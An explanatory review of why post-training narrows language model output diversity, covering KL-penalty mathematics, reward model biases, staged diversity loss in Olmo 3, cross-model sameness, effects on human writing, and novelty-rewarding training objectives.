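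The evidence is compatible with Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that post-training barely changed small models' preference for predictable stories. They studied models acting as judges, whereas HelpSteer records people's judgments. A reward model can learn a preference from those judgments regardless of how its own training has affected its preferences.

#### Four equally good jokes

Suppose a base model tells four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Raising the four probabilities to this power and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the last column of the table.

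| Joke | Base model | γ = 1.29 | γ = 3.85 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

Preference training made the first joke more than ten thousand times as likely as the fourth, up from four times as likely, although no rater thought it was funnier.

The γ of 6.7 is only an illustration, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token. If every joke is 20 tokens long, the average is a twentieth of the total, so a bonus of 0.57 per unit of the average equals about 0.03 per unit of the total. At β = 0.1 that makes γ about 1.29, and the probabilities of the four jokes hardly change. At β = 0.01 it makes γ about 3.85, and the first joke makes up 71% of the output.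 This conversion is also crude, because the answers in HelpSteer are not 20-token jokes, but it suggests that the measured bias produces severe collapse only when the KL penalty is weak or the answers are very short.

### Small gaps in the reward

Collapse can occur even when raters are unbiased. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio formula to draw two conclusions that hold for any reward.

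When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher reward, by odds that grow exponentially with the reward gap divided by β. A gap of 0.01 at β = 0.001 gives odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues use a gap of 0.1 at the same β, which they describe as a common setting, and get odds of about 2.6 × 10⁴³ to 1. Rewards have no fixed unit, so the size of a gap matters only relative to β. When β is far smaller than the usual reward differences between good answers, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

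A reward model will almost never give two good jokes exactly the same score, and the difference may have little to do with quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, several of them near the top of the field. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. The reward models' scores also varied with how closely the text resembled the style of particular language models. These biases do not all favour typical text, which counts against typicality bias as a complete explanation, but they do create many small, arbitrary differences in score that training can magnify.

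#### Equal rewards

If two answers receive the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and their odds under π* are the same as under the reference model. Four jokes that start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and receive equal rewards stay in those proportions, whatever β is. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer typically receives 1 and every wrong answer 0.

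GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another source of collapse, because a correct but unusual solution never becomes more likely relative to a correct and familiar one. That is true, but the lopsided distribution comes from the base model, not the training. If the base model spreads its probability over many correct solutions, so will the optimum. Weakening the penalty will not make a rare solution more likely relative to a familiar one. That requires a different reward, such as the one GX-Chen and colleagues propose, which is higher for good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

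#### Choosing β

GX-Chen and colleagues show that only a narrow range of β keeps both the familiar answer and the better one. In their example, the familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 0.017, and the better one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.0026. The two are equally likely under π* when β is about 0.13. At β = 0.2 the familiar answer is nearly twice as likely as the better one, and at β = 0.05 the better one is ahead by about 22 to 1. No single β can balance hundreds of good answers, each with its own reward and reference probability.

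The example also shows that a weak penalty favours whichever answer the reward ranks highest, which may be an unusual one. Typical answers gain from a weak penalty if the reward contains a bonus for them, as Zhang and colleagues argue it does. Under a strong penalty, typical answers keep the lead they had under the reference model.

### Majority preferences

The same exponential can also amplify the majority's preference on questions where people disagree. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two answers' rewards equals the log odds that a rater prefers the first. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is log 4. The optimum divides this gap by β and exponentiates it, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, 4 to 1 becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues, who proved the general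 result, point out that the trained model would then give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability.

They apply this to wording as well as to opinions, arguing that the trained model will use one of two synonyms nearly all of the time even if a rater has no strong preference between them. The size of the effect depends on β. A 51 to 49 split becomes about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, and about 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. If the split is exactly even, the choice depends on how often the reference model uses each word.

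The KL penalty is all that keeps the model from giving a 51% majority's answer every time, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Slocum and colleagues blame the way this penalty is built. It combines a reward for varied output (entropy) with a term that discourages text the reference model rates as unlikely (cross-entropy), and a single number, β, sets the strength of both. The entropy reward needs a weight of 1 to reproduce the raters' own split, but developers use much smaller values of β because they don't want the reference model to dominate. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the two parts separate weights.

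Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem either, because the reference model's probabilities then have their full effect. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a model to suggest tea rather than coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the product of these two sets of odds, so it suggests tea only 21% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would suggest tea 99.8% of the time. The KL term over-represents the raters' majority choice when β is small and the reference model's most likely answer when β is large.

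Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that, in most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the probability that the two shared. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length partly explains the reference model's imbalance, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. Replacing KL with another measure from the same family doesn't remove the bias towards the reference model, since that model is still part of the formula. The bias would remain even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly.

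Whether this matters depends on why the raters disagree. If a fifth of them are wrong about a fact, discounting their ratings makes the model better. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that other researchers think much of this was random error. If so, favouring the majority reduces the effect of those errors. But if the minority has a different sense of humour, favouring the majority removes jokes that many people would have enjoyed.

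### "The penalty keeps every answer possible"

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that seems to contradict all of this. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, because an exponential is never zero. The paper concludes that the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution" and so avoids mode collapse.

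The proof correctly shows which answers are possible, but mode collapse concerns how often they occur. The fourth joke in the example still has a probability of about 0.00008 when γ is 6.7. Someone who asked for a joke a thousand times, as Jentzsch and Kersting did, would have roughly an 8% chance of seeing it at least once. An answer at odds of 10⁴³ to 1 against also has a nonzero probability, but nobody will ever see it. A useful guarantee would set a minimum probability for each good answer, and when β is small, the KL penalty provides no minimum high enough to matter.

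### Collapse beyond the optimum

Everything so far assumes that training finds π*. Real training can end up with less diversity than π* has, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Since the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two. But in repeated runs of ordinary training across a range of β values, all but one ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula for the optimum does not account for this unless the base model almost always answered 1 to begin with.

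In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation based on how the model learns. They consider a simplified learner that changes in small steps to increase its average reward. In each step, the model's internal score for an answer rises by the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

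Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the other half of the output is wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The first one's score rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second one's at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The first answer's lead grows only because it was already more common, and the larger lead increases the difference in the next step.

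Collapse is not inevitable under this objective when training includes a KL penalty, though Sinha and colleagues say it is. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's odds, and in the simplified setting training comes to rest at π*. Sinha and colleagues reply that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. The two analyses are compatible. Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged at the optimum, but with a weak penalty the model can drift far from those odds before the penalty corrects it, and developers may stop training before then.

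Dymetman gives another reason, which would apply even if the training procedure were perfect. With pass-or-fail rewards, as β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. Every answer would then be valid, and the variety among valid answers would remain. But a language model writes one token at a time and may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. It can memorise one valid answer much more easily. When β is small, any gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the memorised answer.

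Dymetman demonstrates this on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. Each symbol's probability depends only on the previous symbol, so the model cannot directly match the third symbol to the first. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the valid sequences it can generate by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered base model would give about 49% to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, which the trained model rarely generates.

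Dymetman presents the extension from this toy model to real language models as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. Large models have access to everything they have already written, so they don't have this particular limitation, though they may have subtler ones. The toy model also shows that increasing a limited model's variety can make its output less valid. The same kind of model can get much closer to the filtered distribution by one standard measure, but then only about 39% of its sequences are valid.

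## How much diversity is lost, and how much of the loss is error

A base model asked the same sum ten times may give five different answers, four of them wrong. If training leaves only the right answer, the output is less diverse but nobody is worse off. But if training keeps only one of five good jokes about coffee, users have lost four good jokes. Measured diversity falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers have to tell mistakes from good answers before they can say how much post-training has taken from users.

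### Losses at each stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every training stage. The 13 checkpoints in the study all have 7 billion parameters and share a base model, which was trained further in three ways. The Think models learned to write out their reasoning before answering through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million examples, all produced by two other models. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both groups then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checkable rewards. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL.

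Karouzos and colleagues tested each model on 15 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, story writing and questions about values. They drew 16 outputs per request and measured the average distance in meaning between them, leaving out the reasoning that the Think models write first. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 sets.

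| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

SFT caused most of the diversity loss on both routes, whereas Liu had traced the loss to preference training. DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models, probably because the Think models had little left.

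Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think models to their two teachers, whose answers cover a narrow range. The Instruct models provide some support for this. Their fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, after its diversity had collapsed, and training on examples from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. But the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they include long reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

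The models lost variety in meaning but not in wording. On the story task, training raised the Think model's score for varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but reduced the average distance in meaning between its stories from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

Turning off the Think models' reasoning did not restore their diversity, and it lowered their accuracy by 18% on one set of school mathematics problems and 32% on a set of harder geometry problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot fix the collapse on its own. That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which tested only one such change and none of the prompting methods that other researchers have proposed.

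### Separating errors from good answers

Six of the task sets have a checker. Three are in mathematics, two are in programming (HumanEval and MBPP), and one, IFEval, tests whether a model has followed instructions about format. For these six, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance between outputs, first among all of them and then among only the correct ones.

Suppose a base model's outputs are on average 0.40 apart and its correct outputs 0.30 apart. After training, the two figures are 0.20 and 0.18. Diversity has fallen by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct outputs, so 60% of the loss is real narrowing and the other 40% comes from making fewer mistakes.

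Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the measured loss of diversity on IFEval, 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. The high figure for IFEval makes sense because many different texts can satisfy a rule about format, and the trained models produced fewer of them.

The figures for programming are less certain because they depend on what counts as a difference between two programs. The main measure compares programs as if they were ordinary text. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead, the Think model scored 0.53 for diversity on HumanEval, while the base and RL-Zero models scored 0.89 on MBPP. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that real narrowing may account for more than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval. The method also needs at least two correct outputs per problem, so problems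 that the base model almost never solves are excluded from its average.

Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly. Majority voting, a common technique, takes the most frequent of several answers. On the school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%. Much of this difference is because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right. The one whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%.

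Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. This happened with every model tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

Variety is more useful when a checker can pick out the successes. On HumanEval, the Instruct model solved fewer problems than the Think model on the first try (81.2% against 87.7%) but more with 16 tries (98.2% against 95.7%).

### Better stories, but fewer kinds

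The conflict between quality and diversity was sharpest for stories, which have no checker. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. For the final Think and Instruct models, the figure was about 2.6, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, so they had gained nothing in quality.

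Model judges are unreliable on fine points of originality, but a margin this wide probably reflects a real difference in quality. But the judge compared only one pair of stories at a time, so its verdicts could not account for how similar a trained model's stories for the same prompt were. Developers who rely on such comparisons could make a model more and more repetitive while its win rate keeps rising.

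Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that researchers should count only the variety that people can use. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify a program's input but leave its purpose to the model. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results on every test input. Their simplest score divides the number of different valid programs by the number of attempts.

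For example, suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which four run and all four do different things, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25. A trained model also writes 16 programs, of which 14 run and do seven different things, so it scores 7/16, or about 0.44. The trained model's working programs repeat each other more, but the user still gets more programs that work and do different things.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern. Preference-trained models often looked less diverse on measures that ignore quality, but they produced more usable variety than base models or models trained with SFT alone. Among the valid programs alone, their output was less varied, which agrees with the Olmo results.

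One version of the score is flawed because it compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote eight identical working programs and eight broken ones would score about 0.53 out of 1, while one that wrote 16 identical working programs would score zero. The score for stories avoids this by multiplying the two quality ratings, so a pair scores low unless both stories are good. It also put preference-trained models ahead, though a language model gave the ratings.

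Which model is better therefore depends on how the output will be used. The trained model is better for someone who wants five story ideas and will read them all, but the base model may be better for someone who can generate thousands of programs and automatically discard the failures.

#### How much diversity is right?

A model can also be too diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people by measuring how likely two answers to the same request are to match or, for programs, how similar they are on average. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

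Before any further training, three of the four small models in the study varied too little on questions from large social surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some varied more than the human programs and others less. Some of the excess variety may be error, because all the human programs were accepted solutions and the models' programs did not have to be.

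Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The paper also proves that the model's chance of a coincidence differs from the human population's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. A model therefore learns the variety in its SFT examples, and SFT doesn't inherently narrow its output. The Think models' examples came from two other models.

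### The same answers from different models

Repetition by one model would matter less if other models gave different answers. To test this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, then compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both began phrases in a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

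The paper's best-known example plots responses to a request for a metaphor about time. One large group centers on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and objected mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which average between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score much higher, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a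 sampling method meant to increase diversity.

The models converge at two to three times the rate that different ideas would produce, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated responses as only a reference for the scale.

The time metaphors were more concentrated than they appear in the plot. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had supplied from 43 models, a different set from the 25 in the plot, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% to weaving, and the rest to many other things. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it is a poor guide to metaphors in general.

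Nobody knows how many people would choose the river, which has been a standard image for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that most of the paid participants had submitted answers written by a language model.

#### Naming a tree

One-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings because two answers either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tool answers. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked just to pick a word. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

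Word frequency does not explain this. If the models had produced each of the same answers in proportion to how common the word is in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total instead of the actual 63%.

People also have favourite answers, but they favour them less strongly than models do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published records of the first example that people gave. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people said "oak". The main exception was countries, where 66% of the American students who made up the human sample named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

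The comparison is inexact because the students were listing as many examples as they could, around 2004, and the shared categories lean towards those with an obvious first answer. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

The census also shows that a model can be unusual either because it repeats answers that other models rarely give or because it samples widely. Parikh scores each model in bits, and each extra bit means that the model's answers are on average half as likely among the other models' answers. The scores run from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a lightly trained model from Microsoft. Claude Fable 5 scores 1.76, partly because it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. Other models rarely give those answers, but a user who asked Claude Fable 5 again would get the same ones. Many of the models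 that score high because they sample widely give ordinary answers when set to choose the most probable word.

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when some moved away from the common answers and others stayed close to them. Two DeepSeek models that share a base model differ by 1.6 bits, so a model's conformity depends a good deal on the training that follows the base model.

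Sameness is harder to excuse in fiction than in naming a tree, since most people who ask for a tree are happy with an oak. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* analyses 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When the models chose names freely, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. In French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register.

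Some of these habits come from particular training examples. The paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Parikh found a less direct link for "serendipity". A larger Olmo base model never gave the word in 199 valid answers. After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%, although it appears in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. In most other categories, the base models already ranked the usual answer first among the likely candidates, and SFT made Olmo's models give it much more often.

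### People who write with models

A person can reject a model's suggestion or combine it with their own ideas, so people who use a repetitive model won't necessarily write repetitive work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence starting idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had help.

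Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. The benefit went mostly to writers who had done poorly on the Divergent Association Task. Their novelty scores rose by 10.7%, matching those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

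Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases were small, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories.

Later experiments had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but reliable loss of diversity. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen assisted result would be more conventional than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

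The effect was stronger in tasks that limit the subject of the ideas than in very open ones. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the researchers compare it to fixation, people's long-known tendency to stay close to an example they have seen. With AI, a great many people see similar examples at about the same time.

#### Polishing and rewriting

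Many people write their own draft and ask a model only to improve it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a project covering more than 880,000 texts and later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one experiment, they had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. Across the project's datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variance in the texts' writing complexity by 21 to 50%.

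Some of the reduction may be an improvement, since polishing also removes clumsy and ungrammatical sentences. Variance in complexity can't distinguish these repairs from the loss of personal style, whereas the checker in the Olmo study could separate errors from good answers. But Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting strengthened some clues to the author's traits and weakened others, which goes beyond correcting mistakes.

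The same study found that the variance fell in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the evidence that AI caused this is uneven. In the abstracts, the variance was already falling and then fell faster, and more AI-written text in a given month predicted lower variance later. In the news articles, it dropped immediately, but the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict the changes. For Reddit, the statistical model allowed for delays of up to 20 months, which is a lot to estimate from two years of data after the release.

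Polishing can also change what a text says. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with the expert feedback the students had used to revise them. The instructions ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence contradicted itself.

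Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models often changed an essay's conclusion and that their edits moved different essays in the same direction, towards support for the cars. They show this with plots that reduce each essay's embedding to two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that such plots can mislead, since in their data two dimensions kept only 25 to 41% of the variation. Word counts avoid this problem. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions typically changed such counts by less than 5%.

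Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that rewriting keeps the core content, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity to the original above 0.95. The two findings can both be true, because swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses a claim but leaves the subject and almost all the words in place. An embedding may therefore barely change.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of research papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2026, where a detection tool had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers that had received one review classed as AI-generated and one classed as human-written. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were one point higher on average, and these reviews focused less on whether a paper was clear or important. If the tool classified most reviews correctly, some reviewers had let AI do part of the judging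 as well as the writing.

How heavily a person relies on the model seems to matter. In a separate trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong view about money may have let it write more of the essay.

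## Training objectives that reward novelty as well as quality

Ordinary preference training doesn't reward a joke for differing from the model's other jokes, so researchers have designed objectives that reward difference as well as quality. Most of these objectives reward either diversity or rarity among the model's own outputs, because both are easy to compute during training. A model can therefore do well on them without producing anything historically new.

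### Paintings that fit no known style

An early example from painting is the Creative Adversarial Network, introduced by Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues in 2017. It modifies the generative adversarial network, an older design that trains two neural networks against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the real ones in a collection. The generator improves by making images that could belong to the collection, and nothing in the older design's training pushes it away from the collection's styles.

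Elgammal and colleagues also trained the discriminator to sort real paintings into 25 styles, such as Impressionism and Cubism. Their generator received one reward when the discriminator classified an image as art and another when it could not classify the image's style. The second reward was highest when the discriminator rated all 25 styles equally likely. Viewers took the resulting images for human work at least as often as they did paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair.

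Neither reward measures a picture's quality. A classifier may also be uncertain because an image is a confused mix of familiar styles, so its uncertainty is weak evidence that the image is novel relative to the history of art.

### Choosing and weighting training examples

Since DPO learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the simplest way to encourage diversity is to change the pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which does this. For each request, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. A threshold ρ defines a top group of answers, with scores near the top of the range, and a bottom group, with scores near the bottom. DivPO pairs the rarest answer in the top group, as the chosen answer, with the most common answer in the bottom group, as the rejected one.

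Suppose a model writes four coffee jokes. A common joke scores 9, a rare one scores 8.8, another common joke scores 3, and a rare piece of nonsense scores 1. Standard DPO would pair the best with the worst, which teaches the model to prefer a common response to a rare one. With ρ at 30%, the top group contains every joke that scores at least 6.6, and the bottom group contains every joke that scores at most 3.4. DivPO therefore chooses the rare joke that scored 8.8 and rejects the common one that scored 3. At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as DPO.

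Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested three measures of rarity: low probability under the model, uncommon words, and assessment by another language model. In one task, the model had to invent a person's first name, birthplace and job and return them in a fixed data format. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. On average across the three attributes, the number of different values was 24% of the number of valid outputs for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO. These results are for the versions of DPO and DivPO that draw new pairs as the model changes. Both methods also raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 46% to nearly 100%, so DivPO increased variety without making the model worse at following the format.

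There is no such checker for the task of listing five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of DPO's 16 lists included "witness". DivPO's lists for that title used 58 different words, compared with 31 in DPO's, and had the same average reward.

Raising ρ increases diversity but eventually lowers quality. In another test, the original Llama model wrote full stories from each method's keywords. At ρ = 50%, the stories contained 921 different words, compared with 708 for DPO, but the reward model scored them below stories that Llama wrote from its own keywords. Varied vocabulary is a limited measure of diversity, since two stories can share few words and still have the same plot.

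#### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the usual pairs but multiply each pair's contribution to training by the winning story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. If two stories about a dog on the moon are 0.2 apart and a third is 0.8 from each of them, the deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A pair won by the third story counts for more than a pair won by either of the others.

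The stories came from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt, and readers' votes determined the winners. Chung and colleagues report that their best model, with 8 billion parameters, was about as diverse as the human stories and similar in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss of quality, as measured by a reward based on Reddit scores. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The modified model's stories included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater.

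The method needs at least three stories per prompt, because with only two, each is equally far from the other. Quality fell when prompts had too few stories. The weighting has no quality threshold, so a poor story that beats a worse one gets extra weight if it is unusual. Chung and colleagues could restore quality by training on better stories or by adjusting the objective slightly.

#### Marking creative passages

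Developers can also restore diversity through supervised fine-tuning, without rewarding it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* did so by training models on enough human answers. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) instead teaches a model to insert markers that open more creative passages, written more like a base model's output. People rated the trained model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

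The training also helped with mathematics, where a model learns from the correct solutions it happens to find. After the same reinforcement learning, models that started from CreativeInstruct did about 4% better on the American Mathematics Competitions and about 5 points better on the MATH benchmark than models that started from the ordinary version.

### Adding or multiplying the scores

Weighting by deviation uses only one kind of difference. Creative Preference Optimization (CRPO), which Ismayilzada and colleagues introduced in 2025, weights each training pair by the sum of several scores, including novelty, surprise, diversity and quality. They trained their models on MuCE, a collection of human answers to creativity tests with people's ratings, and report that the models' output was more novel, diverse and surprising than that of strong alternatives, including GPT-4o, with no loss of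 quality.

An improvement like this could come from the new data, the new objective or both. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) describes two comparison models built from the same base and data, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by ordinary DPO. Only a gain over both could be credited to CRPO's objective.

Adding scores is a problem because a high score for novelty can make up for a low one for quality. The table compares adding with multiplying, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

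| Output | Quality | Difference from other outputs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar joke | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Fresh joke that works | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Fresh joke with a weak ending | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Random words | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

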